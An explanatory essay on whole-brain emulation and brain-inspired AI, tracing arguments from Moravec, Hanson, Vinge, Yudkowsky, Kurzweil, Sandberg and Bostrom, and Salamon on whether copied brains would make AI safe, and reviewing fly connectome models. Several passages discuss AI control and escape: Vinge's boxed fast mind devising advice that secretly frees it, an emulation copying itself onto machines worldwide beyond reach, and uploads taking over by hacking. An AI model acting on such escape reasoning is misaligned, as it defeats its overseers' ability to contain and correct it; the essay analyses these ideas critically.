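# Brain emulation as a route to AI, and whether copying a brain would make AI safe

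## What are brain emulation and brain-inspired AI?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed way of running a mind on a computer. Researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves essentially as the original brain would. People informally call this "uploading". Nobody has done it for a human or any other mammal, and the field's real progress so far has been with animals as small as worms and flies. Brain-inspired AI uses some principle or part of the brain's design in an AI system, without copying any individual's brain.

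Both ideas matter to AI safety because some writers have long held that AI copied from a human brain would be safer than AI that engineers design from scratch. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what is copied and on what "safer" means.

### What there is to copy

A brain is a network of cells called neurons. In the simplest model, which goes back to Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in 1943, a neuron fires an electrical pulse (a spike) whenever it receives enough stimulation and otherwise does nothing (Leugering, 2024, *Neuromorphic engineering*). Neurons pass signals to one another mainly at junctions called synapses, which vary in strength. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and connections grow and disappear. Neuroscientists call these changes plasticity, and they are how a brain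 learns and remembers.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) explains why a connectome alone is not a working model. To map a connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. The images show which neurons connect to each other, but very little of the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires. So researchers also want recordings of activity from living brains, to set the model's parameters and then to check whether it behaves as the animal's brain does.

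### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where a program can reproduce the workings of another machine closely enough to run that machine's software. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) applied the term to brains in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford. In their usage, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal causal dynamics that produce those results, at some suitable level of description.

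They also give a stricter version. Take a system whose state at time t is x(t). At each step an input I and a rule f determine the next state, and the system gives off an output that depends on its state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within a tolerance, when it starts from nearly the same state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Without that condition, a system with different inner workings could count as an emulation if G were chosen to produce the same outputs.

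No model of a brain is likely to meet the strict definition. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start out almost identical will come to behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise and the copy to behave within the range expected of the original. By this standard, an emulated person could act differently from the original, as long as the original might plausibly have acted that way too.

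Much of the difficulty lies in determining what "some suitable level" is. The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail, from broad modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that somewhere between these extremes is a cut-off below which finer detail makes no functional difference, and concede that whole-brain emulation is infeasible without one. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, most of the experts placed the necessary detail between the fourth level (the spiking of neurons and the changing states of synapses) and the sixth (which adds the concentrations of chemicals inside small compartments of the cell).

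Zanichelli and colleagues keep the 2008 distinction but tighten it. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the real brain. They also separate being an emulation from being a faithful emulation, since a model may have the right kind of internal workings and still make poor predictions about the animal.

Their example of the difference is a language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the statistical patterns of the text, so it can convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions when questions stay close to what the diary covers. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely produce a plausible but invented answer. A true emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory from its trace in the brain, or report that there is none. The model can't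 do this because a diary contains far less information than anyone would need to work out the state of the diarist's brain.

This matters for safety because the situations in which a powerful AI could do the most harm are likely to be new. If a system only imitates a kind person's past answers, there is no particular reason to expect it to be kind in situations those answers don't cover. A faithful emulation would copy whatever made the person kind.

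Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish an emulation that shows the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species from one that keeps most of the memories and skills of a particular brain. Only the second kind would let anyone choose whose character to copy.

### Three routes to general AI

*The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes three routes to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as smart as humans in most or all respects. In de novo AI, programmers devise algorithms for intelligence without copying a brain. Today's language models are an example. In neuromorphic AI, researchers study the human brain and copy certain key features of its architecture, producing an intelligence with some similarities to ours. Whole-brain emulation starts with a scan of a particular person's brain. Eth agrees with the philosopher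 Nick Bostrom that neuromorphic AI is the least safe of the three.

The routes require different kinds of knowledge. De novo AI needs computing power and AI research. Neuromorphic AI needs computing power and a conceptual understanding of how brains process information, though engineers can fill gaps in that understanding with their own algorithms. Emulation needs less conceptual understanding but much more detail about the brain, and researchers disagree about how much more. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that large-scale scanning of dead tissue and laboratory experiments on neurons could provide enough. Eth is very doubtful, because so much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and synapses, and thinks emulation will probably require nanoscale probes that can record there in a living brain.

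The boundaries between these routes are not sharp. Eth puts a copy of a generic human brain somewhere between neuromorphic AI and emulation. A partial emulation, a working model of some of a brain's parts or functions, also falls short of a whole person or animal. Even de novo AI has roots in brain science. In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*, Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) trace artificial neural networks back to the neuron models of the 1940s, and note that image-recognition networks borrowed operations that physiologists had found in the visual cortex. These networks are not copies of a brain, but "brain-inspired" is a matter of degree, and readers can infer little from the label alone.

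*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls brain emulation an alternative pathway that is independent of advances in machine learning. "Independent" seems too strong, because better AI can speed up emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues credit AI software with much of the recent progress in tracing neurons.

### Why brain-like chips are a separate matter

Neuromorphic hardware, which is easily confused with neuromorphic AI, consists of computer chips whose circuits imitate neurons and synapses. The engineer Carver Mead introduced the word "neuromorphic" for analogue circuits of this kind, but people now use it for many kinds of brain-inspired computing, according to *Neuromorphic artificial intelligence systems*. An ordinary processor fetches its data from a separate memory. A neuromorphic chip keeps memory and computation together, and its units communicate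 by sending spikes when something happens, according to *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026).

Any of the three routes could use such chips. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) fitted a model of an adult fruit fly's connectome, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, onto twelve of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The model ran orders of magnitude faster than it did on conventional hardware. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) simulates neurons of a tiny worm on the same type of chip. But *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) adapts a language model to it, and a language model is de novo AI regardless of the hardware. Conversely, a single ordinary graphics processor can now run a model of an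 insect's entire nervous system.

So the chip is no evidence about whether anyone copied a brain. It can run programs faster and with less energy (*Spike-driven Large Language Model* cites an energy saving of up to ten times for language models on Loihi 2), but it doesn't make them more humane or easier to understand.

### Marr's three levels

Someone can have a copy of a thing without knowing how it works. People usually describe this difference using terms from *Vision* (1982), in which the vision scientist David Marr argues that a full understanding of any information-processing machine has three levels. His example is a supermarket cash register.

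The top level is the task, meaning what the machine does and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because the rules that shoppers find reasonable define addition. Under these rules, buying nothing costs nothing, and the order of the goods does not affect the total. Paying for the goods in two piles comes to the same amount as paying for them all at once, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price.

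The middle level describes the algorithm and how the machine represents numbers. Most cash registers use Arabic numerals, add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds nine. Adding in Roman numerals would require a different procedure to reach the same total.

The bottom level is the physical implementation, which in a modern cash register consists of wires and transistors. A child who adds with pencil and paper may follow the same algorithm in a very different physical form.

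Emulation copies the brain at the bottom level. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might help with safety, places detailed simulation of whole brains at this level. The copy reproduces how the neurons behave but not what they are made of, since it runs on silicon. If the copy is good enough, it also reproduces the brain's algorithms and tasks, even if nobody has identified them. Similarly, an electrician could copy a cash register wire by wire and get a working register without learning that it adds. The 2008 roadmap relies on this when it assumes that its engineers need not understand the whole brain.

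Neuromorphic AI copies the brain at a higher level than emulation does. Hassabis and colleagues, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, say they want the brain's algorithms, architectures, functions and representations, which are roughly Marr's top two levels, and that its precise physical mechanisms matter less to them. Confusingly, they contrast this with "neuromorphic computing", which they use to mean attempts to mimic the specifics of neural circuits. De novo AI need not copy the brain at any level, though it may perform some of the same tasks, such as recognising a face, and neuroscientists may later discover that a brain uses a similar algorithm.

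The neuroscientist Pillow (2024) finds that Marr's scheme has proved less useful than people hoped, and complains that Marr favours the top level too much. According to the cognitive science encyclopedia OECS, some philosophers of science object to treating the levels as independent layers, and regard them as simplified descriptions of one integrated mechanism. These objections do not refute the modest point that a complete inventory of parts does not include an account of what the parts compute.

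### Three claims about safety

The idea that an AI would be safe because it was copied from a brain combines at least three claims. The understanding claim is that people would find such an AI easier to understand. The values claim is that an emulated person would keep human motives and so be safe. The control claim is that people could test, contain and correct emulations more easily than other AI.

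Different claims about the safety of emulations are easy to confuse. Within about a page, Eth argues that emulations would come with human safeguards such as compassion, that psychology and psychiatry would help people screen them for antisocial tendencies, and that humanity could probably "pull the brakes" on a dangerous one. The first claim is about the emulations' values, and the other two are about control. Each claim can be true even if the other two are false, so evidence for one may not support another.

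Suppose a company emulates a kind and honest nurse. The copy is faithful, so she is still kind, and the values claim holds. But the scientists who scanned her don't know which of her circuits make her so. She also thinks a thousand times faster than her supervisors and has put copies of herself on machines all over the world. Nobody could stop her, so everyone's safety depends on her values not changing.

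Or suppose that neuroscientists have worked out, at all three of Marr's levels, how a human brain comes to want things, and that an army builds an AI that works the same way. Its engineers understand it completely and can explain every decision it makes. But it learned what to want on a battlefield, and it has spread to computers the engineers can't reach, so it is neither kind nor under their control.

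*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) includes a thought experiment in which a company can control an emulation without knowing how its brain works or assuming that its values are good. The fictional company, OpenMind, makes an emulation called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To learn her deepest values, it secretly places her in virtual situations that set them against the interests of humanity. If she turns out to be hostile, OpenMind can decline to let her out of the secure virtual environment.

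## Who first argued that a copied brain would be safe, and why?

Most of the writers who popularised uploading in the 1980s and 1990s predicted it because it looked easier than designing an intelligence from scratch, or wanted it because it would let people live longer and think faster. They did not say it would be safe. The argument that emulation is a safer route to AI came later, and its most careful early advocates accepted many of the earlier writers' worries.

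### Uploading without a promise of safety

In *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec describes an operation in which a robot surgeon moves a patient's mind into a computer. The patient stays awake throughout. The surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain, writes a program that models this layer, and adjusts the program until its signals match those of the living tissue. The patient can press a button to let the program briefly replace the layer, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then makes the switch permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer down. Eventually the skull is empty and the patient wakes up in a new body.

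Moravec wants uploading to let people take part in the discoveries of intelligent machines, not to make AI safe. He expects the machines to overtake people anyway, and finds it disappointing that people might spend a long life listening to them explain their discoveries in baby talk. In his story a robot performs the surgery, so very capable machines exist before anyone uploads, and uploading can't be the safer thing to build first. The robot also relies on a thorough understanding of how human brains are organised, which the understanding claim would treat as a benefit of copying rather than a requirement for it.

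He also doesn't claim that uploaded people would keep their values, since he expects them to change a great deal, mostly by choice. Someone who thinks a thousand times faster than before may find the world unbearably dull, so one of the first things they would want to edit is their capacity for boredom. They would then need more memory for their longer trains of thought. Later they would trade memories, skills and attitudes with other people, until most of what they remembered had happened to somebody else. Nobody could count on such a mind to want what the patient wanted.

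Moravec's comments on kindness are about robots that engineers design. If a robot keeps a rough model of what other minds feel, its designers can add a module that treats distress in those minds as a sign of trouble, and the robot will learn to avoid causing it. Moravec (1999), in *Robot*, goes further and predicts that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values". But these robots learn from people, as children do, and are not copies of anyone's brain. In *Mind Children*, Moravec looks forward to machines that maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, so that human culture no longer needs human biology.

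In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson considers what would happen if emulation arrived before human-level AI. He thinks this fairly likely, because intelligence is very hard to understand and design. Computers might match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to program them with human-level intelligence. Meanwhile, neuroscientists might learn how small units of the brain, such as synapses and cells, change state when they interact, which would be enough to build an emulation.

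Hanson compares uploading to porting software, moving a program to a new kind of machine without rewriting it. A programmer who knows the language of the original can port it without understanding what the program does. Likewise, people would make an upload with little understanding of the brain above the lowest levels. So Hanson's argument already did not rely on the understanding claim in 1994. He also expects the first attempts to go badly. A model that gets an important detail wrong, such as how hormones regulate emotion, would probably go mad or try to kill itself.

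Hanson considers whether uploads might seize power, and compares them to short people, who could in principle rise up tonight and kill all the tall people. They don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall, and partly because they can't tell who would be killed next. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so Hanson concludes that people should let uploads live, work, lend and trade among them, and that treating uploads as property would be especially unwise.

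This is a claim about politics, and it gives little reason to prefer uploads to other AI. Hanson says in a footnote that a similar argument applies to any AI capable of wanting to revolt. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the control claim, because keeping emulations in a sealed virtual world to test them is the kind of segregation that Hanson thinks leads to revolts.

Hanson recommends speeding up research on uploading. He argues that if politicians delay it, computers will keep improving in the meantime and the eventual change will be more sudden. He thinks a sudden change is more likely to cause military and social instability, and would give the first few people to upload a bigger advantage over everyone else. He compares early uploading with late uploading and doesn't discuss whether either is safer than de novo AI, so his recommendation is not an early argument for emulation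 as a safety measure.

### Are human motives a good place to start?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked whether it would be safer to start from a human. He predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He didn't list copying a brain among the routes to it, but he gave special attention to intelligence amplification, his term for making people smarter with computers, networks and eventually direct links to the brain. He expected this to be easier than pure AI because humans already embody solutions to the hardest problems, so engineers could build on a person without first working out what a person is. Others gave much the same reason for emulation.

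Vinge had hoped that amplifying people would also be clearly safer, but reports with regret that he could not show it. It might create a sinister elite. Worse, people have evolved over millions of years to treat competition as deadly, and he suggests that a mind engineers built from scratch might be gentler than one with a core of "fang and talon". An emulation would have the same core as an amplified human, so the same worry applies. But Vinge says only that a mind built from scratch *might* be gentler, and doesn't explain how its designers would make it so. Leaving out human aggression would not by itself give it a human's concern for others.

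He also argues that nobody could confine a superhuman AI for long. He asks readers to imagine being locked in their house, with only a limited data link to guards who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner could spend a year devising advice that seems helpful but would also set them free, and only about half a minute would pass for the guards. Vinge argues that building strict rules into the AI's mind wouldn't help either, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less capable, and competition would favour versions without them.

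The prisoner in this story is a human mind running fast, as a sped-up emulation would be. So Vinge was arguing against the control claim before anyone had made a detailed case for it. His argument depends heavily on the prisoner's speed, though, and is much weaker against an emulation that its keepers run at normal human speed.

Hanson raises a different problem for the values claim. Even if every upload keeps its original's values perfectly, the values of the whole population can change. He imagines that someone offers to pay for a copy of an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She may well agree if the copy could earn enough to find life worth living. If wages are high enough, the copy could even borrow the money for her own hardware and pay it back. Each lawyer who reasons this way keeps copying herself until wages fall to the least she would accept. The lawyer willing to work for the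 least then does much of the work, and her copies may make up a large fraction of all contract lawyers.

This selection would favour capable people who value life even when it is hard and has few comforts. It would also favour a relaxed attitude to death. Some uploads might think that losing a copy is no worse than forgetting a party because they were drunk. They could take gambles that more squeamish uploads would refuse, in which the copy would probably go broke and lose its hardware. Lenders would speed up this selection by seeking out people with extreme or pliable values, because those people would be the most likely to repay.

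This is a problem for anyone who bases the values claim on the accuracy of the copy. Selection acts much faster on uploads than on humans, because an upload's copy starts with exactly the same values and is ready to work at once, whereas human children differ from their parents in what they care about. More accurate copying therefore makes values drift faster. Hanson doesn't regard this as a disaster. He expects total wealth to rise and thinks almost everyone could gain if governments handled the change sensibly. But in his account, uploads don't guarantee that future minds will care about what most people care about now.

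Both of these writers worried about what humans are like. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001) is more concerned with how unlike humans an AI could be. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length work from the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), he traces stories about AIs as enemies, allies or comrades to human social instincts, which he says evolved. He considers selfishness an evolved trait too, and calls the idea of an AI staging a human-style political rebellion absurd. He defines a Friendly AI by how it behaves, and says the term does not imply copying the human instincts for friendship.

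On this view, Vinge's fear of inherited aggression is a reason to avoid human-like minds. But the same reasoning also makes copying attractive, because an AI that doesn't inherit human selfishness doesn't inherit human kindness either. Yudkowsky discusses an example that sceptics like to raise, in which someone asks an AI to solve a famous mathematical problem and it turns the whole Solar System into a computer to do so, killing everyone. He notes that the example alarms audiences because they already know this would be unfriendly. People have a great deal of inner machinery for making such judgements, and Yudkowsky hopes to build an AI that fully understands it. Copying a brain would be another way to get this machinery, which is the basic idea behind the values claim.

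Yudkowsky also rules out any safeguard that works only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. He argues that these safeguards may work for a while but will fail in the long run. The fictional company OpenMind's secret tests of Emma depend on a false belief, because she must not know that her world is virtual. But Yudkowsky is warning about AI that may become far more intelligent than people, so his argument counts less against testing an emulation that is no smarter than its original.

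### Understanding a brain or copying it

In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) proposes reaching human-level AI by reverse-engineering the brain. He wants researchers to discover the brain's principles of operation and then build machines that use them. He says they need to understand how neurons process information, but don't need to copy their digestion or other unwieldy biology. Engineers could replace a region of millions or billions of neurons with an algorithm that does the same job with much less computing power. He cites existing models of a couple of dozen regions as evidence that this works.

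Kurzweil also discusses uploading, but this plan is for neuromorphic AI. It comes closer to the understanding claim than anything in Moravec or Hanson, because engineers would need to understand the brain's methods before building the machine.

Critics told Kurzweil that the brain was too complicated to copy. The neuroscientist Anthony Bell, for example, argued that molecular processes inside neurons interfere with their signals too much for us to treat the neuron as a separate level of computing. Kurzweil replied that much of this complexity is only apparent. The human genome holds about 30 to 100 million bytes of information after compression, and he guessed that two thirds of this describes how the brain works. Describing the state of an adult brain would take at least thousands of trillions of bytes, over a hundred million times as much as the design. He explained the gap by comparing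 the brain to the Mandelbrot set, an endlessly intricate picture produced by repeating one short formula. In the cerebellum, which has more than half of the brain's neurons, a few genes lay out a pattern of four cell types, and growth repeats it billions of times with random variations.

The comparison helps Kurzweil less than he thinks. A short recipe can produce something very hard to understand, as the Mandelbrot set itself illustrates. The recipe is also probably the wrong place to look for what a mind wants. By Kurzweil's own account, the brain's thousands of trillions of bytes of information start out largely random and become meaningful as a person learns. A particular person's loyalties and scruples are therefore mostly in those bytes. Engineers who understood the recipe might know how brains acquire values but not which values a given brain had acquired.

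Kurzweil has a well-known line that AI "will reflect our values because it will be us". He expects many separate groups to develop AI, customers to accept or reject it at each step, and people to take it into their own bodies and brains. The "us" is a merged population of humans and machines, so although the line sounds like the values claim, his argument doesn't involve copying anyone's brain. *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* objects, "But which of us?", and argues that it would be the wealthy and powerful at first. Emulation raises the same question, since somebody has to choose whose brain to scan.

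Kurzweil is less confident than his slogan suggests. He cites Yudkowsky's warning that designers of self-improving AI have to get it right the first time, and answers that there can be no absolute protection against such AI. He says no purely technical strategy will work, because a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures that a lesser one devised. He therefore rejects the control claim for powerful AI of any origin. His alternative, which he admits is vague, is for people to foster liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge in society now and hope that the machines adopt them.

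In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom set out to show how far researchers could get without the understanding of the brain that Kurzweil wanted first. They distinguish detail knowledge, which covers how a piece of the brain is organised and how it responds to signals, from functional understanding, which covers why it is organised that way. They argue that engineers need only detail knowledge to emulate a brain. This would consist of a database of all the relevant low-level facts about the brain and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment.

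Sandberg and Bostrom developed Hanson's idea of porting into a research programme. Their approach makes emulation look attainable because researchers can improve microscopes, automate scanning and study small components one by one without waiting for a theory of the mind. They could therefore say that emulation had a well-defined goal and seemed reachable by extending existing technology. They contrasted it with AI, where in 2008 nobody had a clear measure of how far away success was.

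But the same premise undermines the claim that people would understand an emulated brain. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that people might learn everything about the brain's parts and interactions and still have no insight into how these produce intelligence or consciousness. If emulation did require functional understanding, engineers would be able to explain a finished emulation, but they would have to explain the brain before building it, which is the difficulty that emulation was meant to avoid.

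Sandberg and Bostrom do hope, more modestly, that an emulation would help neuroscientists understand the brain. It would be an ideal test bed for experiments, and even a complete list of the brain's parts could help them as genome data has helped cell biologists. That understanding might well come, but only after further research, and perhaps long after the emulation was running.

*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* does not present emulation as a way to make AI safe. Its opening reasons for studying emulation include its value to neuroscience, its economic effects, backup copies of people, and help with old questions about mind and identity, but not safer AI. The 2007 workshop behind the roadmap deliberately left out ethics and social consequences. The roadmap even lists as a benefit that partial results could be useful in AI, which later writers on safety found alarming.

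So by 2008 the understanding claim and the values claim applied to different proposals. Kurzweil expected engineers to understand the system they built, but it would not be a copy of any particular person. Under Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal, engineers would copy a particular person, perhaps without being able to explain how her mind worked.

### Emulation as a platform for building safe AI

In her talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Anna Salamon makes the safety argument that the earlier writers had not made. The talk presents joint work with Carl Shulman. The transcript that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published is undated, but Salamon recommends the 2008 roadmap in it, so the talk came after the roadmap.

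Her argument has roughly these premises:

1. AGI could change the world very fast, because people could copy it and run it on quicker hardware, many copies could work together, and it could improve itself.
2. Most ways of changing the world on that scale would kill us, and possible values vary so widely that it is very hard to design an AI with acceptable ones.
3. Emulations are a relatively known quantity, because they are copies of people and have human values.
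4. This familiarity lets people prepare more of the safety measures before the technology arrives.
5. An arms race tempts developers to give up safety for speed, and fast emulations would give whoever was ahead much more time to think.
6. Operators could restart an emulation from the same saved state, test it again and again, and place it in a carefully chosen role.
7. Emulations might coordinate more easily and take a longer view than ordinary people, since they could live indefinitely and would have seen radical technological change already.
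8. Emulations that speed up along with their computers would find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.
9. Emulation is not a stable end state, because if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster.

Salamon hedges the third premise, which is the values claim. She says emulations would "maybe" care about keeping people as they are, and she mentions the downside of human values while showing a picture of marching soldiers. The fourth and sixth premises belong to the control claim. She does not make the understanding claim. She calls emulations a known quantity because people are familiar with how humans behave, not because anyone can explain how the brain works. She compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a programmer's term for a program so tangled that it is hard to modify. She takes this as a sign that an emulation would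 not be built for improving itself piece by piece, though she adds that people could still try out variations and copy whichever worked.

In discussing the premise about arms races, Salamon says that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in developing a nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead had emulations that ran a thousand times faster than people, its four years would become four thousand years of thinking time, which it could use to work on safety. At a hundred times human speed, it would still have four hundred years. This assumes that there is enough hardware to run the emulations that fast, and that the project's leaders use the time for safety rather than to build a more powerful and dangerous AI.

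The eighth premise draws on Yudkowsky's joke about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Faster computers make dangerous experiments easier. But if emulations speed up as quickly as the computers do, then from their point of view the computers never get faster. Hanson had noticed in 1994 that computers would seem slow to a fast upload, but he drew only the economic conclusion that uploads would use them less.

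Hanson had also considered restarting a mind from a saved state. He feared that somebody would combine such restarts with drugs or torture, repeating the experiment until the upload's values changed to suit an investor. Salamon lists restarting as an advantage because it would let operators test people thoroughly and build organisations more predictable than their members. She compares this to Foucault's Panopticon, a structure for controlling people's behaviour, and calls the vision "sort of" dystopian. She concedes that moral objections might prevent anyone from doing it. Whether restarting makes emulations safer depends on who does it and what they want.

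Salamon gives several reasons, besides the speed of emulated researchers, why a world of emulations would not last. A single clan of copies might take over, either economically or by hacking. Competition might erode human values, as it does in Hanson's story. She regards four outcomes as stable: totalitarianism, human extinction, an intelligence explosion that people control, and one that they don't. Neither the present world nor a world with emulations is among them, so on her account both must give way to one of the four.

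She thinks that passing through a period of emulation would probably improve the odds of a good outcome. This is much more modest than claiming that a copied brain is safe. Even if she is right about everything, somebody still has to work out how to build a safe AGI, and emulations would only give them more time and better conditions for doing so.

Salamon is least sure whether anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs computing hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. She thinks computational neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck, so more research funding might help there. But progress in all three would also speed up brain-like AI, and she leaves open whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more. She also mentions that a partly controlled AGI might develop emulation, which could then help people build a more advanced AGI. She says only that it is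 at least worth investigating whether to accelerate brain research as a stepping stone.

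## How far has brain emulation got?

Nobody has yet emulated any animal's brain to the standard that researchers in the field have set. Researchers have complete wiring maps of a worm and a fruit fly, and can run rough models of both. Zanichelli and colleagues, who surveyed the field in September 2025, estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation. They divide the work into three steps: recording activity in a living brain, mapping its wiring after death, and building a model that fits both. They expect recording to delay work on larger brains for longer than the other two steps.

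### Recording a living brain

Modellers need recordings of neural activity to fill in what a wiring map doesn't show and to test the finished model. They can test it by holding back part of a recording and checking whether the model predicts it.

The two main methods of recording neurons have opposite weaknesses. In calcium imaging, researchers engineer animals whose neurons make a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires an electrical spike. They then film the glow through a microscope. This can cover about a million neurons at once in the cortex of a mouse, but recordings of whole brains usually take only 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to separate the spikes of many neurons. Electrodes time each spike to the millisecond, but they pick up only a few hundred to a few thousand neurons close to the probe. A newer method, voltage imaging,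 films the electrical changes directly. Researchers have used it to record tens of thousands of neurons in young zebrafish at nearly the speed of spikes, though only for short periods.

Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that recording capacity, which combines the number of neurons and the speed of recording, has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. But they find that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The closest attempts covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*. These recordings last only minutes or hours, and researchers often have to hold the animal's head still, so the recordings miss most of what it does in its life. A million neurons is only about 1% of a mouse's brain. Zanichelli and colleagues think physical constraints will keep complete recordings of mammalian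 brains extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

Most recordings also leave out chemistry. Brains use hundreds of neuromodulators, chemicals that change how neurons respond to their inputs, and researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of them.

Watching neurons fire doesn't show which ones cause others to fire. If two neurons fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To find out, researchers use optogenetics, which makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that a flash can switch them on or off. Zanichelli and colleagues want many more of these experiments, because passive recordings often fit several different models equally well.

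### Mapping the wiring

Researchers can take as long as they like to image dead tissue, so mapping does not face the same physical limits as recording.

In October 2024, the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult female fruit fly's brain, containing 139,255 neurons. Software traced the neurons in images of the brain, and people corrected its mistakes, such as merging two neurons into one or cutting a branch short. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) puts the proofreading for the first version at 33 person-years. Other software predicted from the images which chemical each neuron uses to signal, which helps modellers decide whether the neuron excites or inhibits its neighbours.

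A larger map followed on 3 September 2026, when Google and the Janelia Research Campus announced the publication of a male fly's connectome. Zanichelli and colleagues had already listed a 2025 version. The map has about 166,700 neurons, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. According to Janelia's *Male CNS Connectome*, it joins the brain of a single animal to its nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The FlyWire brain map lacks the nerve cord.

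Neither map records how strong each synapse is. Expansion microscopy might help. Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells, so that synapses are visible under ordinary light microscopes, and they can label particular proteins at the same time. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by a co-author of the 2025 survey, says that researchers can now expand brains to twenty times their normal size. It also describes protein "barcodes" that give neurons distinct colours, which makes them much easier to trace.

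Mapping a brain's wiring destroys the brain, so researchers who want both activity and wiring data from one animal must record the activity first. Zanichelli and colleagues find that such paired datasets are exceptionally rare, and that the few that exist often lack the molecular labels a modeller would need.

### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

Modellers turn a map into a working model by adding rules for how each neuron responds to its inputs. They can represent a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, or divide it into compartments and calculate the currents in each. They have to measure or guess more values for a more detailed model.

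Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, used one of the simplest options for the entire fly brain. Each neuron in their model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit. Inputs raise or lower its voltage, which drifts back to a resting level in between. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the unit fires a spike and resets. In simplified form, the voltage v of neuron i follows

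τ dv_i/dt = (v_rest − v_i) + g_i(t)

where τ sets how quickly the voltage drifts back and g_i is the effect of recent inputs. When neuron j fires, it changes g_i by an amount w_ij, which comes from the map:

w_ij = k A_ij

A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i, with a minus sign if j is inhibitory. Mineault points out that every neuron in the model has the same resting voltage, threshold and time constant. The constant k is also the same for the whole brain, and the team found it by trial and error. So the model's neurons differ almost only in their wiring.

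The team then switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons. After a few synapses, the activity reached MN9, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. A real fly extends its proboscis when it touches something sweet. The team also used the model to correctly identify neurons that respond to taste and that a fly needs to start feeding.

For a harder test, the team used the model to predict which neurons in the feeding region would make the motor neuron fire. They checked these predictions by switching on the corresponding neurons in live flies with optogenetics and watching how the flies behaved. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in a Russian science newspaper, notes that some predictions held and others failed. The model also predicted how attractive and unpleasant tastes interact. When the team stimulated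 the model's antennal touch neurons, activity spread to a small set of neurons that make up the known circuit for antennal grooming.

This is good evidence that wiring explains a lot about how flies feed and groom. The model was crude, so its makers had few ways to tune it to give the right answers, and the experiments on live flies could have proved it wrong.

Success in modelling a fly is weaker evidence about people. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely determines what the fly's circuits do, while learning matters much more in the mammalian cortex. A model that works for a reflex shared by all flies might do much worse at predicting what one person has learned to care about.

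### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly that walks around a sandpit, cleans itself and eats. Futurism quotes cofounder Alexander Wissner-Gross as calling it the first embodied whole-brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly."

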